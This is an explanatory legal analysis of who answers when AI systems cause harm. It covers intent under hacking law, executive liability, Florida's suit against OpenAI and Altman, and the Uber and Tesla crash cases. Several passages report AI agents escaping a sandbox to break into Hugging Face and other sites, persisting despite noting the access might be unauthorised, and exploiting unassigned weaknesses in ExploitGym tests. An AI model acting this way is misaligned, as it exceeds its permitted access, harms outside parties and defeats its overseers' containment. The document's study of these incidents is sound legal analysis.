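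The precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite do not remove this difficulty. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a student released a program that spread across the early internet and crashed many computers. He did not mean to crash them, but he designed the program to get into computers he had no permission to use. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a court allowed a claim over a software update that the company sent on purpose but that unintentionally damaged a car. Both defendants intended the access and did not expect its effects, whereas OpenAI did not expect the access itself.

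In August 2026, a federal appeals court considered who "accesses" a computer when an AI agent does the work. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose agent shops on Amazon's website for Perplexity's customers. The court held that Amazon was unlikely to win under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) because the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers (Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026)). OpenAI had set its own agents to work, so on similar reasoning a court might say that OpenAI accessed Hugging Face. That would establish who acted, but it might not show that OpenAI intended the access, whereas a shopper who sends an agent to Amazon wants it to go there.

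Britain may have a similar gap. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a hacker is guilty only if they know the access is unauthorised. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* raises the question of whether it should be an offence to release a harmful system negligently or recklessly. If no such offence exists, the wider senior-manager test makes little difference, because the manager has committed no crime that could be attributed to the company.

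### When earlier incidents make a company reckless

Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer, argues that only the first company whose agents hacked somebody could say it had not known this was possible, and that after several incidents, another one is at least "knowing".

That goes too far for the CFAA. In 1986 Congress changed the mental element of the access offence from "knowingly" to "intentionally", and the Senate committee explained that the access had to be the person's conscious objective. A company can know that its agents might break into a system and still spend a lot of money trying to prevent it.

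Repetition can still make an accident nearly certain. Suppose each run of a test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in a break-in, and the runs are independent. The chance of at least one break-in in *n* runs is

1 − 0.999ⁿ.

The chance of at least one break-in is about 10% for 100 runs, about 63% for 1,000, and over 99% for 5,000. A company that plans 5,000 runs and believes these figures is practically certain that someone will suffer a break-in. The legal scholar Kenneth Simons has discussed this kind of statistical knowledge. A builder of many skyscrapers can be almost sure that some workers will die, yet the law does not treat the builder as knowingly killing them. That seems right if the builder took proper precautions, but if it did not, recklessness describes its fault better than knowledge does.

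Under the usual American definition, a person is reckless if she consciously ignores a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Earlier incidents matter mostly because they help prove she was aware of the risk. How much they prove depends on how similar they were and who had heard of them.

OpenAI had several warnings, some stronger than others. On 11 May 2026, researchers from OpenAI and other organisations published the paper that introduced ExploitGym. In their tests, GPT-5.5 completed 210 tasks but got credit for only 120, because in the other 90 it exploited a different weakness from the one assigned. This showed that models would depart from the assigned method, but not that they would attack outsiders. The researchers also found that OpenAI's normal filters stopped the model before it acted in 88.2% of runs and blocked every exploit attempt in the rest.

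The incidents later that month were much more similar to what happened in July. OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki and RubyGems, a platform for sharing code, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Outside researchers uncovered both incidents. If someone who approved the July test already knew about them, the case for recklessness would be fairly strong. If only an unrelated team knew, a prosecutor would again face the problem of pooled knowledge.

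OpenAI could reply that it had a sandbox and a good reason for switching off the filters. Voss mentions a popular comparison with a crash test, in which engineers may remove a car's brakes without committing a crime. The comparison helps OpenAI only if the sandbox contained the agents, as a closed track keeps a test car off public roads. By July, OpenAI's staff had seen agents get out onto the internet, so the strength of the sandbox was in doubt.

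Former officials disagree about what prosecutors could do. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, quotes Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, as saying the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly. Kiran Raj, a former senior official at the department, thinks it would be hard to attribute an agent's intention to its company. Kash Patel, the FBI's director, has suggested focusing on people who create models to commit crimes, which would leave out all the companies that have reported accidents involving their agents.

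Recklessness is enough for some other crimes, including involuntary manslaughter and, in many states, endangering people's lives. So the same careless test could be a crime if the agents shut down a hospital's equipment and a patient died, but not if they only stole data. In civil cases, recklessness may also allow a court to award punitive damages. In California, a victim seeking punitive damages from a company generally has to show that an officer, director or managing agent was personally involved in the misconduct or approved it.

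Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record the risks they considered before switching off any safeguard, and who approved the decision. A careful record can show that the company took the risk seriously, but it can also prove that the person who signed it knew about the danger, which gives a court another reason to examine what she did next.

### Proposals for dealing with intent

In a 2024 article, the Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin call AI systems "risky agents without intentions" and argue that the law should apply objective standards to them. A court could presume that an AI system intended the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its actions, or compare its behaviour with a reasonable standard of care. It could then hold the people and companies that use the system responsible. Courts already do something similar when they judge a careless driver by what a reasonable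 driver would have done, whatever he was thinking. In *The Phantom Agent* (2026), Gervais and Nay defend a related view. They describe legal intent as a tool for allocating blame and managing risk, and say that courts have long inferred or even invented it. They would attribute an AI system's conduct to identifiable human principals.

Objective standards work well for compensation. The main objection to using them in criminal law is that they remove the difference between an accident and a crime, which the guilty-mind requirement exists to protect. If a court presumed that OpenAI intended whatever its agents could foreseeably do, it would convict the company of deliberate hacking on evidence of carelessness. Creating an offence of carelessness with a lower penalty would be more honest.

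Mihailis Diamantis, who also proposed treating algorithms as employees, argues in *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020) that algorithms can be part of a company's mind. He draws on the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who imagined a man with memory loss, Otto, who writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. They argued that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because he always has it with him and trusts what he has written in it without checking. By similar reasoning, if a bank lets software decide who gets a loan, the information the software relies on could count as something the bank knows, even if no banker has seen it.

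This theory fits software that a company has put in charge of its ordinary business, but it fits much less well when the company distrusts the system. Otto relies on his notebook, whereas OpenAI had put its agents in a sandbox because it did not trust them with the internet. Even for trusted software, the theory could attribute too much knowledge to a company, since a language model contains an enormous amount of information that nobody at the company has used. And if thousands of businesses rent the same model, it is hard to say whose mind it extends.

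Mukherjee and Chang's "operational agency" is a method of weighing evidence, and it does not give the AI system a mind or legal personality. After an accident, a court would treat how the system pursued goals as a proxy for intent, how it predicted the results of its actions as a proxy for foresight, and its safety measures as a proxy for care. The court would then graph the causal links between the people, companies and AI systems involved, and use the graph to trace and divide the blame. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent for a market report, and the agent creates further agents that copy protected material on a large scale. The user's request was innocent, so the court would look for choices by the developer or deployer that made the copying likely.

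The objection is that a proxy for the system's intent is not evidence of a person's intent. The records of the Hugging Face attack show agents trying persistently to break in, and some of them writing that this might be unauthorised. The records show much about how the agents worked and may help to prove that OpenAI's safeguards were poor, but they cannot prove beyond reasonable doubt that anyone at OpenAI wanted the break-in. The method is therefore most useful in cases about negligence or recklessness.

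*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post, proposes that courts decide whether the AI system itself had the necessary intent, instead of looking for a guilty human, and then treat its actions as the company's own. This would close the gap in hacking law, and courts could use the agents' written reasoning as evidence. But a reader replied that establishing an AI system's legal intent would probably be a mess, and preferred strict liability for the riskiest uses. Strict liability is better for compensating victims, because they would not have to prove an AI system's intent. It would not justify calling a company a criminal when everyone who worked there had been careful.

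## When executives and directors answer personally

A company's liabilities are its own, and holding an office in it rarely makes someone personally liable for them. Proving that the company was careless, or even that it knew of a danger, therefore does not make its managers liable. Florida's suit over ChatGPT names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant, while California's suit over the Hugging Face attack does not. To hold Altman liable, Florida will have to prove more than that he was in charge.

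US law has several routes to personal liability, and most victims can use only the first.

| Route | What makes the individual liable | Who can bring the case |
|---|---|---|
| Taking part in a wrong | She committed, ordered or approved it | The injured person |
| Consumer protection law | She took part in an unfair or deceptive practice or could control it and, if she is to pay money, knew of it | The FTC or a state attorney general and, under some state laws, consumers |
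| Responsible corporate officer doctrine | She had the power to prevent or correct a violation and did not | Mainly prosecutors |
| Duty of oversight | She made no real attempt to monitor a major risk, or consciously ignored warnings | The company, or shareholders on its behalf |
| Duty of care in making decisions | She was grossly careless in reaching a decision | The company, or its shareholders |

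### Taking part in the wrong

A person who commits a wrong is liable for it even if she was doing her job, and so is an executive who orders or approves one. In *Frances T. v. Village Green* (1986), a woman asked her condominium board for better outdoor lighting after a burglary. The board did nothing, and when she put up her own lights, it told her to remove them. An intruder attacked her the night she switched them off. The California Supreme Court let her sue the directors personally, holding that they could be liable if they had authorised the harmful conduct, or if they should have known of a hazard under their control and carelessly failed to act.

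In the bakery example, Tallis's chief operating officer is more exposed to personal liability than its directors, because she personally ended the human check on outgoing reports, while they approved a budget after seeing one slide. But the bakery lost only money, and courts are less willing to hold an individual liable for a careless decision that causes only financial loss. Many courts would want evidence that she was involved in the false report itself.

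Government agencies have an easier test to meet. Under the FTC Act, a court can issue an order against someone who took part in an unfair or deceptive practice or had the authority to control it. To make that person pay, the FTC must also show that they knew about the deception, were recklessly indifferent to it, or suspected it and avoided finding out. Florida's consumer protection statute requires courts to give great weight to federal courts' interpretations of the FTC Act.

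In 2022 the FTC brought a case against the alcohol delivery company Drizly and its chief executive, James Cory Rellas, after a hacker took data on about 2.5 million customers. The FTC alleged that both had received warnings about the company's security two years earlier. Under the settlement, Rellas did not have to pay anything, but he must set up a security programme at any company he later runs that collects data on more than 25,000 people.

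### Crimes an executive did not know about

Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, a court can convict an executive of a crime without proof that she knew about it. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the head of a drug company that had shipped adulterated and mislabelled medicine. *United States v. Park* (1975) concerned rats in a Baltimore warehouse owned by Acme, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Acme's president, John Park, had heard about the problem and left it to his subordinates. The Court held that prosecutors had to show only that he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and failed to do so. An executive can raise the defense that she was powerless to prevent it. Park's fines totaled $250, but in 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for two egg producers whose eggs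 had spread salmonella.

Courts apply this doctrine only under certain statutes, mostly those on food, drugs and pollution, and not to crimes that require intent, such as hacking. It could apply to an executive whose company sells defective AI software that counts as a medical device. It probably wouldn't apply to one whose company's agents broke into another company's servers, as in the Hugging Face attack, even though somebody at OpenAI had the authority to stop the tests after the June alert.

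### The duty to keep watch

Directors also owe their company a duty to oversee it. The main cases come from Delaware, where many large US companies, including OpenAI, are incorporated. Under *Caremark* (1996) and *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), directors breach this duty only if they utterly fail to set up a system for monitoring the company's risks, or set one up and then consciously ignore it, so ordinary carelessness is not enough.

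*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the first kind of failure easier to prove. Three people died after eating Blue Bell ice cream contaminated with listeria. The company's board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for hearing about it. The Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder's case proceed because food safety was "mission critical" to a company that made only ice cream. *AI Accountability from the Outside In* (Petrin, 2026) suggests that the same reasoning may help claims about AI that is central to a company's business, though Delaware's courts have not yet tested this. In 2023 a Delaware judge extended the duty of oversight to officers in a case about sexual harassment at McDonald's. The defendant was David Fairhurst, the company's head of human resources, and the judge held that officers must watch for problems in their own areas.

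Controlling its agents is surely mission critical for OpenAI, but a claim against its directors over the Hugging Face incident would still be hard to win. The directors could cite the Safety and Security Committee as evidence that they had a system, and a shareholder would have to prove that they received the warnings of May and June and ignored them. They could not use the same defence if it happened again. Petrin quotes John Coates, a Harvard law professor, on the boards of Meta and Alphabet after a jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive design. Coates said that directors who have seen such evidence of harm cannot simply ignore it.

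Hugging Face could not bring an oversight claim, because OpenAI's directors owe their duty of oversight to OpenAI. A shareholder can sue on the company's behalf, but any damages go to the company, and the board usually decides whether to sue. After dismissing the claims against McDonald's directors, the judge also dismissed the claim against Fairhurst, because there was no longer a good reason to take the decision to sue him away from the board.

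OpenAI's main business is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake, generally 2%, can sue over how the directors strike that balance, so outsiders cannot.

### When a safety cut is a protected business decision

An executive who cuts safety spending has a strong defence if her shareholders sue. Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors made a decision on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that it was best for the company. Unless the claimant rebuts this presumption, the judge will not ask whether the decision was wise. The rule exists partly because judges are not experts in running companies and see a decision only after it has gone wrong, and partly because shareholders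 want directors to take some risks.

The board in the negligence example might study the engineers' conflicting estimates of the risk, question them and decide to spend the $2 million on something other than the monitoring system. If the loss then happened, a jury could find the company negligent, but the directors would almost certainly owe the company nothing. The same would usually be true of a decision to release a model a month early.

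The directors could lose this protection if they did not inform themselves before deciding. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held directors liable for approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting without reading the terms. Tallis's board had only a single slide, so it could face a similar claim. A director may also lose the protection if she stood to gain personally in a way that shareholders did not. The rule does not cover deliberate lawbreaking, so a board may not decide to break a safety law because the fines would cost less than obeying it.

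Reading an AI-written summary may not be enough to inform a director. Delaware lets directors rely in good faith on reports from officers and suitable experts, but Petrin points out that this provision doesn't cover AI tools. He also discusses *ASIC v Bekier*, a 2026 Australian case in which the judge did not object in principle to directors using AI to get through their papers, but warned them not to let summaries replace careful reading.

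Even careless directors seldom have to pay. The year after *Van Gorkom*, Delaware allowed companies to adopt a charter provision that frees directors from paying damages for breaching their duty of care. In 2022 it extended this to senior officers, except in suits brought by the company or by a shareholder on its behalf. Neither protection covers disloyalty, bad faith or knowing violations of the law. An executive who cut safety spending is therefore most at risk of personal liability if she hid the risk from the board, ignored a warning she understood, or knew that the cut was illegal.

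The business judgment rule protects directors against claims by the company and its shareholders. In *Frances T.*, the court held that it did not protect directors against a claim by a person they had injured. An executive's decision can therefore breach no duty to shareholders and still make her liable to someone outside the company, if she was personally involved enough.

### Florida's case against Altman

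On 1 June 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued five OpenAI organisations and Altman in a state court in Highlands County. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) contains ten counts. Four are under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, and the others are negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraud and public nuisance. Every count except fraud names Altman.

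Most of the complaint is about what ChatGPT told its users, including Phoenix Ikner, who killed two people at Florida State University in 2025. The state makes these main allegations about Altman himself:

- In 2024 OpenAI brought forward the launch of its GPT-4o model to the day before a Google release and tested it for one week when it needed months. Altman personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time.
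- In December 2022 he assured the board that a safety panel had approved features of GPT-4, some of which it had not approved.
- In 2023 he told OpenAI's president that, on legal advice, a new model did not need a safety review. The company's general counsel said he was confused about where Altman had got that impression.
- He promised 20% of OpenAI's computing power to a team working on how to keep advanced AI under control. The team got 1–2%, mostly on the oldest machines.

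The GPT-4o allegation is the most useful to Florida because it describes a particular decision that Altman made, against advice, about a product that then reached the public. If Altman misled the board, that may be a wrong against the company, but it did not mislead a user in Florida. The computing allegation is about a budget, and users have no right to a fixed share of OpenAI's computers. But it could help the deception claims because OpenAI had announced the team publicly. Florida also alleges that Altman directed safety policy and chose which ChatGPT features to release, which would help show that he had the authority to control what OpenAI did.

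Florida takes much of this from the press, mainly Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's April 2026 investigation in The New Yorker, so the state will need witnesses or documents to prove it. It will also have to connect Altman's decisions to harm in Florida. In its complaint, Florida names five people on whom it says GPT-4o had a devastating effect, but Ikner is not one of them.

Florida is seeking civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. To prove wilfulness, it need only show that the defendant should have known the conduct was unfair or deceptive. If a court treated 100,000 misled users as separate violations, the maximum would be $1 billion. Florida also seeks damages, including triple and punitive damages, and permanent orders against misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks and collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent.

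Altman, who lives in California, may be able to argue, as OpenAI cannot, that Florida's courts have no power over him. In *Doe v. Thompson* (1993), a woman sued the chief executive of a convenience-store chain over poor security after an attack at a Florida store. The Florida Supreme Court held that the state's courts had no power over the executive, who had made his decisions in Texas on the company's behalf. The court made an exception for fraud and other intentional misconduct. Florida alleges that Altman acted wilfully and benefited personally, which may bring him within the exception, but the state left him out of the fraud count, which will not help its argument.

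Florida and OpenAI spent the summer arguing over which court should hear the case. By July it was in federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon (Breckenridge (2026), *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*). Florida wanted it back in state court, while OpenAI resisted a return to a state jury (Tom's Hardware, *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*). Florida had been careful to bring only state-law claims, and in September a judge sent the case back to state court (Dickerson (2026), *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

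In the latest reported step, on 28 September, Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the motion cites the Hugging Face attack and other incidents involving OpenAI's agents. The motion also uses OpenAI's public support for outside limits against the company: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." Uthmeier invited Altman to join the request if Altman meant what he said about slowing down.

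Florida requested an injunction against Altman as well as OpenAI, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Naming him probably makes little practical difference to the injunction, because an injunction against a company normally binds its officers too. It matters much more for the penalties and damages, which he could otherwise leave OpenAI to pay.

Florida is also conducting a criminal investigation. Uthmeier opened it in April over whether ChatGPT had advised Ikner (Fischer, 2026, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*). The Florida Attorney General's Office said it was ongoing when it announced the civil suit. Criminal charges would be much harder to prove, because helping someone commit murder generally requires an intention to help.

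OpenAI responded to the civil suit by calling ChatGPT a general-purpose tool that hundreds of millions of people use for legitimate purposes. It added that its models had repeatedly encouraged the suspects in two Florida killings to seek real-world support, and that it had cooperated with the police. In three private suits over the university shooting, OpenAI argues that it is not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). It has also raised a free speech defence, which a victim's widow is contesting (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). If these arguments succeed in Florida's case, they will also help Altman, since he cannot have taken part in a wrong that OpenAI did not commit.

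### Private suits against founders and chief executives

Before Florida sued Altman, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued him and OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. They made the same allegation about GPT-4o, that Altman had overruled safety staff who wanted more time. They also sued unnamed employees and investors, which let them add people later who had worked on the launch or pressed for it. A woman suing anonymously in San Francisco later named Altman too, in Edelson's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026), as did Elizabeth Mall, in a *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* in federal court in Tallahassee.

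Megan Garcia's case went further. After her 14-year-old son's suicide, she sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, along with Google and Character's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. The founders objected that a court in Florida had no power over them, much as Altman might. In May 2025 the judge let most of the claims go ahead. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle on undisclosed terms.

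The founders' agreement does not show whether they were at fault or whether they paid anything themselves. No court is known to have held an AI company's executive personally liable for what a chatbot told a user. Naming an executive can still help a claimant, because it makes it easier to question him about his own decisions and may push the company to settle. These effects are also a reason for judges to dismiss such claims early if they allege nothing beyond his job title.

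### Who pays when an executive loses

An executive who loses in court often does not pay the damages herself. A Delaware company may indemnify a director or officer whom an outsider sues, which means covering her legal costs, damages and settlements, if she acted in good faith and reasonably believed she was serving the company's interests. When a shareholder sues on the company's behalf, the company can generally cover only her legal costs, because otherwise it would be paying damages to itself. But it may buy insurance that covers the damages and settlements.

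Directors' and officers' insurance usually excludes deliberate fraud, but the exclusion often applies only after a final judgment, and most cases settle before then. Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner found 13 cases in the 25 years up to 2005 in which outside directors of US public companies (those who were not also executives) had paid their own money in shareholder litigation. In *Van Gorkom*, the insurer and the buyer of the company paid nearly all of the $23.5 million settlement.

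### Whether personal liability would make AI safer

Supporters of personal liability point out that the people who make a decision rarely pay for it. If OpenAI has to pay California, the money will come from the company and ultimately from its investors. An executive who released a model too early may have collected her bonus and left by then.

The effect of personal liability on a rare disaster is weaker than it seems, however. Suppose an executive earns a $200,000 bonus by cancelling the $2 million monitoring system, which raises the chance of a $500 million loss from 0.1% to 1%. If she cares only about money, the threat of liability will deter her only if the accident would cost her personally more than

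$200,000 ÷ 0.009 ≈ $22 million.

Few managers have that much to lose, and a fully insured manager would lose nothing. Prison or a ban from the industry would worry her more, since she cannot pass either on to an insurer. Otherwise, the law has to make a penalty more likely, for instance by punishing a reckless decision even if no accident follows.

Personal liability may also make executives too cautious. An executive who is liable for every failure but receives only a small share of the gains has a reason to refuse even sensible risks. Capable people may turn down jobs in safety, where something is most likely to go wrong. If liability depends on what executives knew, they may also avoid asking about incidents. Danaher's work on the retribution gap suggests that angry victims may settle for whoever is easiest to blame.

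Petrin would move away from personal liability. He thinks companies should owe a duty to use AI safely whether or not any individual made a mistake, and managers should be responsible mainly for having proper systems and controls in place. This duty would simplify compensation because victims would not have to identify a careless employee, but it would do little about the executive with the $200,000 bonus. The case for holding someone personally liable is strongest when she made an identifiable decision after a clear warning, such as overruling safety staff or restarting a test that had already gone wrong, and weak when she merely ran the company whose AI did something nobody expected.

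### Naming the responsible person in advance

British financial regulators decide who is responsible for what before anything goes wrong. Under the senior managers regime, which began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms, each senior manager needs a regulator's approval and has a written statement of her responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in her area, the regulator can fine her or ban her from the industry. But the regulator has to prove that she did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position, so she is not liable for everything her staff or their software does.

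Regulators have already used the regime to fine an executive over a technology project. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them could not use their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 they also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to make sure that TSB properly checked whether its main IT supplier was ready. British rules forbid financial firms from paying such a fine for an employee or insuring against it.

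Regulators have brought few cases like Abarca's, and a customer who has lost money cannot use the regime to sue a manager. The regime also covers only finance, so it would not apply to an AI developer just because its models are dangerous. But it deals with a problem the Hugging Face attack exposed, the uncertainty over who at OpenAI could approve restarting the tests. Under a similar regime for AI developers, a named executive would have held that responsibility before the tests began. The executive would have had good reason to ask what other teams had seen in May, and OpenAI would have found it harder to blame whichever staff were on call.

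## How blame is divided between company, operator and machine

The British regime names a responsible person in advance, but elsewhere investigators, prosecutors and juries usually divide the blame after something goes wrong. Partly self-driving cars have produced some of the clearest examples, because they often carry a person who is supposed to take over when the system fails. That person, the manufacturer and the software can all contribute to the same death.

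### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving system killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to supervise the system. She was looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television show.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her first as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and a cyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, 1.2 seconds before impact, it could no longer avoid one. Uber had designed it not to brake hard if braking would only make a crash less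 severe, so it relied on Vasquez to respond. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

The car was a Volvo with its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies thought the two systems would interfere with each other. In 20 simulations that varied Herzberg's movements, Volvo's braking avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

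Uber's self-driving unit had no dedicated safety manager. It originally put two people in each car but later removed the second. Cameras filmed the operators, and between April 2017 and February 2018 managers who checked the videos found 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones, of whom they fired nine and retrained nine. But managers seldom checked unless someone had reported a problem, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had looked at Vasquez's videos, though she had driven the route 73 times. Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in the unit, warned executives by email that the test cars were often in accidents and that some operators seemed poorly trained.

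The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision and its failure to deal with "automation complacency", the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, put more emphasis on the company, calling the collision "the last link in a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not put safety first, according to Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber's 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019). The NTSB does not assign legal fault, and federal law bars claimants from using its reports as evidence in a suit for damages.

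In March 2019 Sheila Polk, the county attorney who reviewed the case, announced with little explanation that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Even the broad federal rule from *New York Central* would not have helped a prosecutor much, because Vasquez was not watching television for Uber's benefit. The prosecutor would have had to prove that the managers' own decisions, such as removing the second operator, were criminally careless.

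Prosecutors charged Vasquez in 2020 with negligent homicide, which carried at least a year in prison. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). Under the agreement, her conviction could become a misdemeanour if she completed the probation (ABC15). Uber reportedly settled a lawsuit with Herzberg's family (FreightWaves, *Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal crash*), so no jury decided how much of the fault was Uber's.

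### The moral crumple zone

Vasquez's case may be an example of what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure she had limited control over, which protects the reputation of the technology.

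One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the reading operators relied on instead was wrong. Managers had also kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with a pipe, and the repair of that pipe set off the accident.

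Elish also discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Under certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a set time to take over, so if the handover then goes badly, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed. Uber's design had a similar effect and left even less time for the handover.

Vasquez is an imperfect example of a moral crumple zone because she had enough control to deserve some blame. Misleading instruments caused many of the mistakes at Three Mile Island, whereas Vasquez was watching television, and the NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less serious. But Uber had caught other operators using their phones, and it had given her the job of monitoring an automated system, which people are known to do badly. Charging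 her was defensible, but it is harder to defend the fact that she was the only person criminally charged.

Moral crumple zones do not form after every accident. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error. The technicians largely escaped blame. Elish points out that they could not see that the machine had malfunctioned, and that by the time the accidents became public, months of inquiries had pointed to the manufacturer. In Tempe, the blame came much faster. The police chief told a reporter within days that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against Vasquez, and television stations repeatedly showed a video of her glancing down.

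Experiments support part of Elish's account. Mads Arnestad and colleagues found in 2024 that people blame a human more for an AI system's mistake if manual control was available, even if she had no time to switch to it. In 2020 Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people about imaginary crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one had made a mistake, people mostly blamed that one, but when both had, they blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues worried that juries would therefore be too lenient with manufacturers.

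### Benavides v. Tesla

In August 2025, a Florida jury found against Tesla over a fatal crash involving Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck a couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt.

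Benavides's family and Angulo settled with McGee and sued Tesla. They argued that the car was defective because Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, did not use a camera to check that drivers were paying attention, and did not make the car brake for obstacles outside its lane. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) lists these claims and disputes all of them. The plaintiffs' lawyers also used statements by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, about how well the cars could drive themselves. Because Musk was not a defendant, his statements could increase what Tesla owed without making him directly liable for any of it.

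Tesla argued that McGee alone caused the crash. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and he admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention. Tesla (2025) also argued that no car in 2019 could have prevented the accident. That is a good answer to the complaint about braking but a weaker one to the complaint about where Tesla allowed drivers to use Autopilot, because a driver who cannot switch the system on has less reason to think he can look away.

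The jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued the losses at $129 million, of which $70 million was for Angulo and $59 million for Benavides's parents (Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025)). Tesla had to pay only its own share of this:

33% × $129 million = $42.57 million.

The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. Fault does not divide these, because they are for Tesla's own conduct. The total was therefore

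$42.57 million + $200 million = $242.57 million.

Punitive damages made up 82% of the $243 million the jury ordered Tesla to pay. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025). That offer was more than Tesla's share of the compensatory damages but about a quarter of the total it was ordered to pay.

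The same division of fault could have left Tesla paying nothing if the victim had been the driver. Suppose McGee had suffered $10 million of harm. Some states would reduce his damages by his share of the fault, to $3.3 million. But most do not let a claimant recover anything if he was mainly to blame, as Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) explains. Most people killed in crashes involving Autopilot have been drivers. In the first trial over such a death, the driver had been drinking and the jury did not blame Tesla at all (Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*). Manufacturers may therefore pay for a defect mainly when it hurts a bystander, even if it hurts the car's buyers more often.

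### The appeal

The trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, holding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal (2026)). Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. The case was pending as of the latest listing by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports Tesla.

| Result on appeal | Compensation from Tesla | Punitive damages | Total |
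|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict stands | $42.57 million | $200 million | $242.57 million |
| Punitive damages capped at three times Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
| Punitive damages limited to the same amount as Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |
| No punitive damages | $42.57 million | None | $42.57 million |
| Tesla not liable | None | None | None |

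The second result depends on how blame affects Florida's cap on punitive damages, which is generally three times compensation. Tesla says the cap should be based only on the compensation it owes after the jury subtracted McGee's share. If the cap is based on the full $129 million instead, it is $387 million, well above the $200 million award.

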